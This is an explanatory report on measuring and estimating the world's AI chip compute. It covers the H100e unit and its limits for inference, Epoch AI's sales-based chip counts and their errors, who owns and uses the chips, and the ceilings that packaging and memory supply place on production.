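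### Utilisation

A total in H100e gives the most that a set of chips could do. Utilisation is the share of that capacity in use, and analysts measure it either as the share of time the chips are busy or as the share of their rated operations they perform. If a company's installed chips are busy 90% of the time and do 40% of their rated operations while busy, utilisation is 90% by the first measure and 36% by the second. Leaving out installed chips that are still waiting for electricity would raise either figure.

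*The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* (Shafiq and Biewer, 2026) reports that well-tuned work typically achieves 35% to 50% of a chip's peak speed, and poorly tuned work as little as 10% to 20%. Meta reported 38% to 43% for training its Llama 3.1 405B model. If two companies run identical sets of chips all day, one could therefore carry out five times as many operations as the other.

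This problem barely exists in mining, because an ASIC normally runs near its rated speed. An AI chip may use only a small part of its arithmetic capacity and still have no room for more work, because it is waiting for data from memory.

### Why the H20 breaks the unit

After the United States tightened its limits on chips' arithmetic speed in October 2023, Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market. It does about 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or 0.15 H100e. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s, which add up to only 224,000 H100e. But it also says the H20 is arguably better than the H100 at inference.

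The reason is that inference has two stages. In the first, called prefill, the model processes all the input tokens together. The chip loads the parameters from memory once and uses them for thousands of tokens, so its arithmetic speed determines how long prefill takes. In the second, called decode, the model writes one token at a time. For each token, the chip has to read the parameters again, along with the KV cache, which stores results from the conversation so far. Decode speed therefore depends mainly on memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between the memory and the processor.

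The H100 has 80 gigabytes (GB) of memory and a bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second (TB/s). The H20 has 96 GB and 4.0 TB/s. Suppose a model has 60 billion parameters of one byte each, and each user's conversation takes up another 1 GB. An H100 can hold the model and 20 users' conversations. Reading all 80 GB takes 24 milliseconds and produces one token for each user, or about 840 tokens per second in total. An H20 can hold the model and 36 conversations, also takes 24 milliseconds to read its full memory, and produces 1,500 tokens per second. In this example, the H20 produces about 1.8 times as many tokens per second as the H100, though it counts as only 0.15 H100e.

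But the H100 can process about 16,500 input tokens per second during prefill for this model, nearly seven times the H20's rate of about 2,500. If the same chip does prefill and decode in turn, the H20 is faster overall only when there are fewer than about 1.5 new input tokens per output token. At eight, the H100 completes requests more than twice as fast. No single conversion rate between the two chips is right for every workload, because the H20 is excellent for short questions with long answers, or for conversations whose earlier text is already in memory, but mediocre for long new documents.

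The H200 is a simpler counterexample. It has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, so it counts as exactly 1 H100e, but it has 141 GB of memory and 4.8 TB/s of bandwidth. In the example above, it would serve 81 users and produce about 2,760 tokens per second, more than three times the H100's rate.

### Links between chips

The largest models don't fit on one chip. Kimi K2.6 has about a trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, they take up 500 GB, so storing them requires at least seven H100s. The chips then have to exchange results for every token.

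Nvidia normally joins H100s by fast links in groups of eight. A group has 640 GB of memory, so Kimi K2.6 leaves 140 GB for users' conversations, or 17.5 GB per chip. A GB200 NVL72 rack joins 72 chips with 186 GB each, so the same model leaves about 179 GB per chip, ten times as much. Companies can also connect groups through an ordinary data-centre network, which is slower.

SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, found that a B200 chip running the model DeepSeek R1 produced 941 tokens per second in an eight-chip server and 4,130 in a 72-chip rack, according to Wing VC's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* (2026).

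The table compares the main kinds of chip. Its memory figures come from SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications*, gentic.news and the manufacturers. The last column gives the largest standard group of chips connected by fast links.

| Chip | H100e | Memory (GB) | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Linked chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1.00 | 80 | 3.35 | 8 |
| Nvidia H20 | 0.15 | 96 | 4.0 | 8 |
| Nvidia GB200 (per GPU) | 2.5 | 186 | 8.0 | 72 |
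| Google TPU v5p | 0.46 | 95 | 2.8 | 8,960 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 0.66 | 96 | 2.9 | 64 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 0.76–0.81 | 128 | 3.2 | 384 |

Google and Amazon design their chips more narrowly around the large multiplications in AI models than Nvidia does. Relative to their arithmetic speed, the TPU v5p and Trainium2 have more memory and bandwidth than an H100, so the H100e understates their decode performance. Huawei partly makes up for weaker chips by linking more of them. The sizes of these linked groups are not directly comparable across companies, because Nvidia's switches let any chip in a rack reach any other directly, while each TPU connects to its neighbours and relays messages through them.

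### The Inference Performance Index

In November 2026, Epoch AI published a unit designed for inference, the Inference Performance Index. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) compares chips by their memory and the links between them as well as by FLOP/s. The index estimates how much of a fixed workload each system can handle per chip, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's GB300, a newer relative of the GB200.

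The workload has to be fixed because a system's output depends on how its owner runs it. Nexithon Technologies cites an industry benchmark of Vera Rubin NVL72, Nvidia's successor to these racks. With 1,536 simultaneous requests, the system produced 48,929 tokens per second in total, but only 32 per user. With five requests, it produced 804 in total and 161 per user. Serving more users at once produces more tokens each time the system reads the parameters but slows the output for each user, so an index has to set a minimum speed per user.

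Epoch AI's headline results are for agentic work, in which a model carries out a long task in many steps, such as writing and testing software. Each step uses the history of the task so far, so the work requires a lot of memory and fast links between chips. In the index for this work, a GB300 equals about 25 H100s, although its 8-bit arithmetic is only 2.5 times as fast. A GB300 in a 72-chip rack also scores 1.9 times as high as a B300 in a group of eight, although both use the same generation of silicon.

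The two measures differ by a factor of ten, and tests on real machines also point to a large gap. AA-AgentPerf, a benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, replays recorded coding sessions to find how many agents a system can serve while meeting targets for speed and waiting time. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports 57.5 agents per GPU for the GB300 and 1.4 for the H200, a ratio of 41. The ratio would probably be higher against the H100, which has less memory. Part of the ratio comes from the targets. An older system that can barely reach the required speed has to serve very few agents at a time, so a slightly lower target could let it serve many more. The benchmark supports a very large advantage for the GB300, but neither 25 nor 41 is a fixed property of the chip.

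The index also gives a higher growth rate for the world's capacity than a measure of raw arithmetic does. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li combined the index with chip sales and found that installed capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6-fold, while installed 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The average unit of arithmetic capacity therefore became about 77% more useful for agents within a year (4.6 ÷ 2.6 ≈ 1.77), as newer chips made up more of the total.

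Epoch AI had earlier calculated that inference capacity for Kimi K2.6 was growing about 3.4-fold a year for both short and long inputs, the same rate as arithmetic capacity. That calculation assumed that every chip was in a 72-chip rack. The newer index takes the links between chips into account, so the spread of large racks could well explain much of the extra growth it shows. But the two estimates also cover different periods and workloads, so the figures alone can't show whether it does.

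### One unit or several?

The best argument for keeping the H100e is that anyone can calculate it from a data sheet and a chip's score never changes. Scores based on real inference can change without any new hardware. Wing VC reports that AMD's MI355X produced 192 tokens per second with one model in February 2026 and 3,660 with the same model in May, after programmers made three changes to open-source software. An inference index would have shown AMD's installed capacity growing 19-fold in three months. That might be useful to a company planning its services, but it would confuse an inspector checking whether someone had installed more chips.

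The H100e also remains a reasonable unit for training, which depends more on arithmetic. ChinaTalk acknowledges that memory and software matter, but uses the H100e on the grounds that nothing better was available.

Shafiq and Biewer argue that a single measure will work less well as chips become more varied. Most AI chips keep their data in separate memory stacked beside the processor. Groq's chips have memory built into the processor itself, which moves data at 150 TB/s but holds so little that a large model needs many chips. The start-up Taalas builds a particular model into the chip's circuits. Such a chip resembles a mining ASIC, so its speed doesn't show how well it can run other models, just as an Antminer's hashrate doesn't show how well it can mine Monero.

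A poor unit can also leave gaps in the law. American export rules use two measures: a chip's arithmetic speed multiplied by the number of bits, and the bandwidth of its separate memory. Shafiq and Biewer give the thresholds as 21,000 for the first and 6,500 gigabytes per second for the second. Groq's chip has no separate memory, so its bandwidth counts as zero, however fast it moves data internally.

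Shafiq and Biewer propose a separate model for each type of chip, with its own bottlenecks. These models would help forecasters but would be hard to write into a treaty or compare across countries. A simpler addition is total memory bandwidth, which Epoch AI already estimates by multiplying shipments of each chip by its bandwidth. In that unit, an H20 counts as 1.2 H100s instead of 0.15. The bandwidth estimate is less certain for the H100 and H200, because Nvidia's accounts combine their sales and analysts have to guess the split. This doesn't affect the H100e, which treats the two chips as identical.

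The most useful record is therefore the number of chips of each model, with the size of each group of linked chips where known. Researchers can convert those counts into H100e for training, or into bandwidth or an inference index for serving users, and redo the conversion when software improves. A total in H100e can't be converted back into chip counts, because 150,000 H100e could be 150,000 H100s or a million H20s.

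## How much AI compute do chip sales imply?

Chip companies rarely publish how many chips of each model they sell, but they publish revenue. Dividing revenue by price gives a rough count. Epoch AI builds most of its AI Chip Sales database this way. Nvidia, by far the largest seller, is the simplest case.

### Nvidia: revenue divided by price

Nvidia splits its data-centre revenue into "compute", which is mostly chips and servers, and "networking", the cables and switches that connect them. In fiscal 2025, which ended on 26 January 2025, compute revenue was $102.3 billion. About 80% of it came from Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100 and H200. Epoch AI works out such shares mainly from Nvidia's quarterly comments to investors, and puts the average price of a Hopper in 2024 between $25,000 and $32,000. The rest is division:

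chips sold = compute revenue × the model's share of revenue / average price

Eighty per cent of $102.3 billion is about $82 billion. That buys 3.3 million Hoppers at $25,000 each, 2.9 million at $28,200 (the middle of the range), or 2.6 million at $32,000. Each Hopper counts as one H100e, so these are also the totals in H100e.

The 80% is a round number. The full model subtracts about 3% for software and cloud services, 13% for H20s and $11 billion for the first chips of the next generation, Blackwell, leaving roughly $75 billion. At the middle price, that buys 2.7 million Hoppers, which matches the quarterly figures that Epoch AI published for 2024.

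Most of the remaining uncertainty is in the price. Nvidia negotiates prices with its customers, and in 2024 alone, reported H100 prices ranged from $20,000 to $40,000. Some of those figures were for a bare chip, and others may have included part of a server. In one cost breakdown, a complete eight-chip server cost 38% more than its chips alone, so Nvidia earns more per chip when it sells complete servers. Most buyers seem to get their servers from other companies, such as Dell, and Epoch AI widened its price range to account for those who buy them from Nvidia.

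### Google: working back from Broadcom

Google developed its TPUs for its own data centres, so until recently there were no TPU sales to look up. It buys them through Broadcom, a chip company that turns Google's designs into finished products and orders them from TSMC. But Broadcom does report its AI revenue.

Broadcom's AI revenue was almost exactly $20 billion in fiscal 2025. Its executives indicated that about 65% of this, or $13 billion, came from custom AI chips and the rest from networking equipment. Epoch AI attributes roughly 90% of the $13 billion to Google, which gives about $12 billion. Other analysts estimate $11 billion to $13 billion.

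Nobody outside the two companies knows what Google pays per chip, so the next step is to estimate what a TPU costs to make. This means adding up the processor itself, the memory, the packaging that joins them, and smaller items such as power parts and testing. For the TPU v6e, the total comes to between $1,600 and $1,900. Broadcom then adds its profit:

price = production cost / (1 − gross margin)

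The gross margin is the share of the price that Broadcom keeps after production costs. If a chip costs $1,750 to make, a 50% margin gives a price of $3,500 and a 65% margin gives $5,000. The same spending buys 30% fewer chips at the higher margin. There is little evidence on the actual margin. The bank UBS estimated 55%, and Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, told investors that a suggestion of 45% to 50% was too low.

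Epoch AI combines all this with a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a random value for each uncertain input, calculates the number of chips, and repeats this many times. The median result is the estimate, and the middle 90% of results form the 90% interval. Suppose Google's spending is uncertain by 10%, the average price by 25% and the mix of models by 20%. The simulation would give a combined error of about 34%. The error would exceed 50% if all three were wrong in the same direction, but that is unlikely. The 34% figure is valid only if the errors are independent. If several inputs rely on the same bad source, the true error is larger than the interval implies.

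The mix of chip models matters because some provide far more computing per dollar than others. The table converts $1 billion of revenue into chips and H100e, using Epoch AI's middle prices. The TPU prices are what Google pays Broadcom.

| Chip | Price | Chips per $1 billion | H100e per $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | $12,200 | 82,000 | 12,000 |
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | $28,200 | 35,000 | 35,000 |
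| Nvidia B200 | $37,000 | 27,000 | 68,000 |
| TPU v5p | $6,000 | 167,000 | 77,000 |
| TPU v6e | $4,100 | 244,000 | 226,000 |
| TPU v7 | $12,000 | 83,000 | 194,000 |

An analyst who wrongly assigns $1 billion to the v5p instead of the v6e therefore underestimates compute by about 150,000 H100e, even if the revenue and both prices are right. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records a similar correction in January 2026. After advice from experts, Epoch assumed that Google had moved to newer TPUs sooner, and also lowered its estimate of Broadcom's margins. These changes raised the estimated number of TPUs by 5% and their total computing capacity by 36%. The current 90% interval for Google's TPUs at the end of 2025 runs from 18% below the median to 22% above it, so the 36% revision was larger than the interval's range in either direction.

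Google's share of Broadcom's revenue is also becoming harder to isolate, because estimators must guess a share for each new customer or chip model. In September 2026, Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4* described growing shipments of TPUs for Anthropic and of custom chips for OpenAI and Meta. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* adds that Broadcom had begun shipping another TPU, the 8i.

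### Amazon, Huawei and AMD

Epoch AI had no useful revenue figure for Amazon's Trainium2, so it started with the chips at two Amazon data center campuses, in Indiana and Mississippi. It estimated that these held about 1.03 million Trainium2s at the end of 2025, then scaled up to include chips elsewhere. Anthropic seemed to be the main user of both campuses and to have 15% to 30% of its Trainium2s at other sites. Amazon and its other customers would use additional chips. If the two campuses hold 78% of Anthropic's Trainium2s, and Anthropic uses 75% of all Trainium2s, the total is 1.03 million / (0.78 × 0.75), or about 1.8 million. The 75% is a rough guess, with a range from 60% to 90%.

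The number of older Amazon chips is even less certain, with estimates for 2024 implying anywhere from 200,000 to a million. Each has about 30% of a Trainium2's speed, so even a million would make up only about a fifth of the total computing capacity of Amazon-designed chips.

For Huawei, Epoch AI compares other analysts' chip counts. For 2025, SemiAnalysis projected 152,000 Ascend 910Bs and 653,000 of the faster 910Cs, while the brokerage Bernstein estimated 350,000 of each. The US Commerce Department put the total at 200,000, though it may have counted only chips made entirely in China. Epoch AI mostly followed SemiAnalysis, because its work was more detailed, and estimated 530,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 450,000 to 620,000. That interval looks too narrow, because it excludes a serious estimate, Bernstein's, which converts to about 390,000 H100e. Epoch AI itself calls its intervals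 for Huawei's unit counts "relatively unprincipled".

Limited disclosure can make AI chip sales easier to estimate. Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer, reported selling 117,436 chips of all kinds in 2025. Subtracting about 7,000 cheap chips for small devices leaves about 110,000 AI chips.

AMD disclosed that its Instinct AI chips brought in more than $5 billion in 2024, but it usually combines their revenue with that of ordinary server processors. For the second quarter of 2025, Epoch AI could only estimate that AI chips made up between 25% and 40% of the combined revenue.

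### Checking the estimates against disclosures

Companies occasionally announce how many chips they have shipped. In late 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 4 million Hoppers and 6 million Blackwells, not counting China. Each Blackwell chip contains two pieces of silicon, and Huang counted each piece, so his 6 million Blackwells are 3 million chips. For the same period, through October 2025, Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million Hoppers, which is about 8% too high, and 2.54 million Blackwells, which is about 15% too low.

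The Hopper comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because Nvidia's disclosure helped Epoch AI choose its price assumptions. Huang also said that the Hoppers had brought in $100 billion, or $25,000 each. Epoch AI's breakdown of Nvidia's revenue implies about $126 billion. At $25,000 each, that would be 5 million chips, a million more than Huang's figure, so Epoch AI favoured higher prices. In January 2026, it found a programming error that had made its 2024 and 2025 prices too high. The fix pushed the Hopper count above Nvidia's figure, so Epoch AI raised its price assumptions slightly, which brought the count back to almost where it had been.

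Blackwell is a fairer test, and the model narrowly fails it. Even if sales in every quarter had been at the top of Epoch AI's 90% interval, the total would be 2.97 million, just short of 3 million. Lower prices alone probably don't explain the gap, because the average Blackwell would have to cost about $33,000, less than the bottom of Epoch AI's price ranges for that mix of models. The model may also have assigned some Blackwell revenue to Hoppers. The 300,000 surplus Hoppers represent about $8 billion, enough for another 215,000 Blackwells, which would close nearly half the gap. Sales of the cheaper B100, which Epoch AI assumes were small, could account for some of the rest.

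In early January 2026, Epoch AI first estimated that Amazon had 2.5 million Trainium2s. Later that month, it wrote in a dataset note that it was "relatively confident" the true number exceeded 2 million. On 5 February, Amazon announced that it had "landed" 1.4 million, so the first estimate was too high by a factor of 1.8. "Landed" could mean either delivered or running, but Epoch AI thinks this ambiguity and the announcement's date add only about 10% of uncertainty.

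The error probably came from assuming that Amazon had many more Trainium2s outside the campuses, not from the estimate of how many were inside them. If the campuses held 1.03 million chips, they had about 74% of all Trainium2s. Using the same evidence, Epoch AI now estimates a total of 1.9 million, with a 90% interval of 1.3 million to 2.7 million. Amazon's figure is near the bottom of that interval.

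The Blackwell error was smaller in percentage terms but affects the global total more. Undercounting Blackwells by 460,000 left out about 1.2 million H100e, because each counts as 2.5 H100e, while overcounting Trainium2s by 1.1 million added about 0.7 million. Epoch AI has since corrected the Amazon figure, and had warned from the start that it was least sure about Amazon.

### The total and its growth

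Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put total sales at over 15 million H100e when the database launched in January 2026. This total mostly covered sales up to October 2025. By May, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put sales up to the end of 2025 at around 20 million H100e. Most of the increase came from the extra months of sales.

The table divides the 20 million among the main designers. The shares are approximate, and AMD's figure stops in September 2025.

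| Designer | H100e | Share | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Over 13 million | 65% | Reported revenue, estimated prices |
| Google | 3.7 million | 19% | Broadcom's revenue, estimated costs |
| AMD | 1 million | 5% | Partly reported revenue, estimated prices |
| Amazon (Trainium2) | 0.9 million | 5% | Amazon's own count |
| Huawei | 0.7 million | 4% | Analysts' counts |

The database leaves out Microsoft's and Meta's own chips, Intel's Gaudi, and the products of start-ups such as Cerebras. Epoch AI thinks these add up to less than 10% of the world's AI compute, partly because a company selling as many chips as AMD would be hard to miss. The database also leaves out gaming chips, some of which people use for small AI projects.

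The total is now much higher. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates Broadcom's TPU shipments in the third quarter of 2026 alone at 800,000 chips, or 2 million H100e, more than half of all the TPU capacity Google had bought by the end of 2025. If the world's computing capacity kept growing at its recent rate of 2.6-fold a year throughout 2026, it would reach about 52 million H100e by the end of the year.

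Epoch AI's growth figures seem to show a slowdown. In January 2026, Epoch AI fitted a trend to quarterly sales since 2022 and found that they were growing 3.3-fold a year (90% interval 2.7 to 4.1), or doubling every seven months. In October 2026, it reported growth of 2.5-fold a year, or doubling every nine months.

The reported doubling time rose from seven months in January 2026 to nine in October mostly because the two trends start at different dates. The January trend included 2023, when sales grew about six-fold as companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT. The October trend begins in 2024. One year of six-fold growth and two years of 2.5-fold growth average just over 3.3-fold a year (the cube root of 6 × 2.5 × 2.5). Without 2023, the average is 2.5-fold. The reported doubling time could therefore have risen from seven months to nine even if sales growth did not slow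 between January and October.

They may have slowed a little anyway. Epoch AI found some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they were not statistically significant and could reflect a lull between generations of chips. Nvidia had not recorded any sales of Rubin, Blackwell's successor, by the end of its July quarter.

Both doubling times describe the capacity sold each quarter, and the accumulated stock can grow at a different rate. According to Epoch AI, the stock tripled in 2025, while new capacity was 2.7 times that of the year before. Growth in the stock seems likely to slow as the effect of the 2023 surge fades.

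### Waiting chips and scrapped chips

Chipmakers record a sale before the chip does any work. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that Nvidia records revenue when it delivers to its immediate customer, which may be a company that assembles servers. Installation adds a further delay. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and later that year said it took weeks.

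Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025 if chips start running one quarter after their sale, but only about 12 million if they take two quarters. The gap is this large because the stock is growing so fast. When the stock triples in a year, a three-month delay means about a quarter of it is not yet running, compared with less than 5% if it grew by 20% a year.

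The database does not subtract scrapped chips, but fast growth keeps the resulting error small. AI chips probably last three to six years, so some sold in 2022 may already have been scrapped. In Epoch AI's figures, all the chips sold in 2022 and 2023 come to about 1.6 million H100e, so removing every one would lower the 20 million total by only 8%. Scrapping will matter more if growth slows, because old chips will make up a larger share of the total.

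### Who owns the chips?

Custom chips are easy to assign to owners because TPUs belonged to Google and Trainiums to Amazon, at least until Broadcom began selling TPUs to others in 2026. Nvidia's chips are harder to assign. The company has said several times that its largest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue, but it has not always meant the same group. "Large cloud service providers" appears to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, while "hyperscalers", the companies with the most data centres, also includes Meta. Epoch AI had to work out which group each statement referred to. If the four cloud companies alone account for 50% of the revenue, adding Meta brings the total to around 60%.

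It then divides that total among the companies. Analysts at Bloomberg and Omdia had estimated that about 19% of Nvidia's revenue through 2024 came from Microsoft and about 9.5% from Meta. Since 88% of Nvidia's revenue that year came from data centres, and these companies presumably bought few gaming chips, their shares of data-centre revenue were about 21% and 11%. Epoch AI raised Meta's share to 13% for 2025, because a share of 11% would mean that Meta spent a smaller part of its investment budget on Nvidia chips than the year before, which seems unlikely for a company racing to build AI.

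These shares could easily be off by a third. Omdia estimated that Meta bought 224,000 Hoppers in 2024, about a third fewer than the 340,000 Meta had said it planned to buy. Meta never confirmed whether it bought that many.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owned around 5 million H100 equivalents (H100e) at the end of 2025, a quarter of the world's total, and that Chinese companies owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips. The five American hyperscalers together owned 71%, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI.

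Epoch AI warns that the ranking of two owners can be clear even when the estimated ranges for their chip counts overlap. Suppose the world has between 10 million and 14 million Nvidia chips, and company A owns 22% of them and company B 18%. A then has between 2.2 million and 3.1 million, and B between 1.8 million and 2.5 million. The ranges overlap, but A has more chips whatever the total is.

### Who uses them?

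Owners often rent their chips to others or divide them among several businesses, so estimating how much compute an AI developer has takes one more step. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives every step of the estimate for Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The last column shows the top of each interval divided by the bottom.

| End of 2025 | Median (H100e) | 90% interval | Top ÷ bottom |
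|---|---|---|---|
| Google owned | 4.98 million | 4.25–5.85 million | 1.4 |
| Google had running | 3.42 million | 2.62–4.55 million | 1.7 |
| DeepMind used | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 2.5 |

The first step down allows for chips not yet installed. The second depends on how Google divides its computing. Google's finance chief said that about half went to its cloud business in 2025. Some of that half ran DeepMind's Gemini models for paying companies, and some of the other half ran search, advertising and maps. Epoch AI assumes that DeepMind had about 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half, or 46% overall, but the plausible range for the overall share is a third to two thirds.

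Meta's AI laboratory is a similar case. Meta owned about 2.3 million H100e, but used many of them to select posts and advertisements for Facebook and Instagram. Epoch AI estimates that the laboratory had between 0.6 million and 1.6 million H100e. The estimate relies partly on offhand remarks on a podcast, and Epoch AI calls the range "vibe-sy".

OpenAI's compute is easier to estimate because the company disclosed that its computing could draw 1.9 gigawatts of electricity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI had the same mix of chips that Nvidia had been selling, worked out the power each kind needs once installed, and got 1.74 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 1.25 million to 2.19 million. Dividing OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing by rental prices gave 1.64 million. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, at 384,000 and 506,000.

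Neither figure for OpenAI includes the chips that Microsoft used to sell access to OpenAI's models through its own cloud service. Counting them could add as much as 25%. Whether they belong in OpenAI's total is a matter of definition.

The estimate of Anthropic's compute, 1.19 million H100e, depends on a leaked memo in which its rival OpenAI put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, about three quarters of OpenAI's. Yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud computing as OpenAI did in 2025. This could be because Anthropic added most of its capacity late in the year, because it paid less for Trainiums and TPUs than OpenAI paid for Nvidia chips, or because the memo is wrong.

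The fifth developer, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), has the narrowest range in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from 551,000 to 700,000 H100e. Most of its chips were in two data centres in Memphis, Tennessee, so Epoch AI could examine those sites instead of dividing up another company's sales.

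## Can factory output and customs records check the count?

Counts based on sales depend on estimated prices, so a second kind of evidence would be useful. AI chips pass through a handful of factories and nearly all then cross a border, leaving records at both steps.

### From wafer to server

An AI chip starts as a silicon wafer, a disc 300 millimetres across. TSMC prints circuits on the wafer with extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes, then cuts it into separate processors. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor. TSMC mounts the processor and memory on a thin sheet of silicon called an interposer, using a packaging process called CoWoS. Companies such as Dell and Supermicro build the finished packages into data-centre servers.

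Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes a dataset that estimates how much of each component Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon use. The table gives the four designers' combined share in 2025.

| Stage | Main firms | What they publish | Four designers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography | ASML | Sales of machines | – |
| Advanced wafers | TSMC | Revenue by chip generation | 10% |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Some HBM revenue | 90% |
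| Packaging | TSMC | Remarks on growth, no capacity figures | 87% |
| Servers | Dell, Supermicro and others | Revenue, no chip counts | – |

TSMC's revenue gives a fairly good count of its wafers. The company earned $8.01 billion from 3-nanometre wafers in the last quarter of 2025. At an estimated $20,000 each, that is about 400,000 wafers, close to SemiAnalysis' figure of 385,000. But a 10% error in the total would be as large as the number of wafers used by all four AI chip designers combined. Apple alone probably uses more 3-nanometre wafers than the four together. Counting ASML's machines has the same drawback, so memory and packaging are better checks.

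### Packaging and memory as ceilings

TSMC's packaging lines limit how many AI chips it can finish:

chips per month = wafers per month × packages per wafer × yield

The wafers here are those TSMC cuts into interposers, and yield is the share of packages that work. Epoch AI uses industry reports to estimate capacity at 35,000 to 40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 a month at the end of 2025, with a forecast of 90,000 to 110,000 a month for the end of 2026.

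Suppose TSMC packages 100,000 wafers a month, each wafer holds 14 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and 95% of the chips work. That makes 1.33 million working chips a month, or 3.3 million H100e. At that rate, TSMC would produce 40 million H100e a year, twice the world's total sales up to the end of 2025.

The number of packages per wafer depends on the size of the interposer. A wafer holds about 29 Hoppers but only 12 of AMD's larger MI300s. The choice of chip matters even more when the count is in H100e. A wafer of Blackwells comes to 35 H100e before subtracting failures, and a wafer of H20s to about four.

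The same calculation gives a ceiling for 2025. If capacity rose steadily from 37,500 to 70,000 wafers a month, TSMC could have packaged about 645,000 wafers during the year. If all of them had been used for Blackwells, they would have made 8.6 million chips, or 21 million H100e. Epoch AI's sales figures imply that companies sold about 13 million H100e that year, well below the ceiling.

The supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sets a second limit on the count. Micron valued the world's HBM market at $35 billion in 2025. At $15 per gigabyte, that buys 2.3 billion gigabytes, enough for 8.1 million of Nvidia's B300s, which carry 288 gigabytes each. HBM prices range from about $10 to $20 per gigabyte, so the limit could be from 6 million to 12 million B300s.

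The tighter limit shifted from packaging to HBM during 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers used 98% of packaging capacity in the last quarter of 2024 but 84% a year later, after TSMC had expanded. Over the same period, their share of HBM rose from under 70% to 97%. New manufacturing capacity takes years to build, according to *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026) from CNAS, an American think tank. A company would therefore struggle to make millions of extra AI chips without taking capacity from customers who would notice.

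### De Vries-Gao's count

De Vries-Gao (2025) used packaging to estimate AI's electricity demand in *Artificial intelligence*, a commentary in the journal *Joule*. He started from analysts' estimates that TSMC packaged 126,500 wafers in 2023 and 327,400 in 2024. TSMC had confirmed only that capacity more than doubled. Analysts also estimated that Nvidia used 44% of the wafers in 2023 and 48% in 2024, and AMD 8% and 10%. De Vries-Gao divided each company's wafers among its chip models and multiplied by the number of packages per wafer.

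| Chips | Wafers | Per wafer | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Ampere, 2023 | 27,642 | 28 | 774,000 |
| Nvidia Hopper, 2023 | 27,642 | 29 | 802,000 |
| Nvidia Hopper, 2024 | 115,059 | 29 | 3.34 million |
| Nvidia Blackwell, 2024 | 43,000 | 7 | 301,000 |
| AMD MI200, 2023 | 10,442 | 16 | 167,000 |
| AMD MI300, 2024 | 32,774 | 12 | 393,000 |

De Vries-Gao's 2024 Hopper count can be compared with sales. Epoch AI's model gives 2.7 million Hoppers for roughly the same year, and Epoch AI cites an estimate of about a million H20s, which are cut-down Hoppers. The total, 3.7 million, is about 11% above de Vries-Gao's count. But JP Morgan estimated that Nvidia used 192,000 wafers in 2024, compared with de Vries-Gao's 158,000. JP Morgan's figure would raise the wafer-based count to 4.3 million. The sales count falls between the two wafer-based counts, so they support it to within about 15%.

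The assumption of seven Blackwells per wafer was deliberately cautious, as Morgan Stanley had estimated 14, and it now looks too low. Nvidia said it had shipped 3 million Blackwells by October 2025, which would have required about 430,000 wafers at seven per wafer. TSMC could package only about 510,000 wafers for all its customers between January and October 2025, and Nvidia's share was around 59%, or 300,000. Adding the 43,000 from 2024 brings Nvidia's total to about 343,000, far too few even if it made no Hoppers in 2025.

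To get from chips to electricity, de Vries-Gao multiplied each model's output by its rated power, which gave 3.8 gigawatts (GW). Nvidia and AMD had used only 57% of the packaging, so including everyone else at the same power per wafer raised this to 6.7 GW. The rest of the server adds at least 79%, for a total of 12 GW. De Vries-Gao then assumed that the machines run at 65% of their rated power on average and that cooling and other overheads add 20%:

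12 GW × 0.65 × 1.2 = 9.4 GW

Over a year, that is 82 terawatt-hours (TWh), or 46 TWh for Nvidia's and AMD's chips alone. De Vries-Gao compares this with the 415 TWh that the International Energy Agency estimated all data centres, excluding cryptocurrency mining, used in 2024.

The step from 3.8 to 6.7 GW is the weakest. Much of the remaining packaging went to Google's TPUs, and de Vries-Gao had no specifications for their size or power. The calculation also assumes that every chip made in 2023 and 2024 was running throughout 2025.

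### Stockpiles, double counting and delay

Factory output includes some chips that never appear in sales figures. Reuters reported that Nvidia had about 700,000 unsold H200s at the end of 2025. Earlier that year, new export restrictions had left it with 600,000 to 700,000 H20s, and it wrote off $1.9 billion of stock. Epoch AI adds such chips back when it estimates how much packaging Nvidia used.

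Adding inventory to sales can also count a chip twice. AMD's half-finished chips in December 2025 were mostly sold in the next quarter, so Epoch AI leaves them out of its inventory adjustment.

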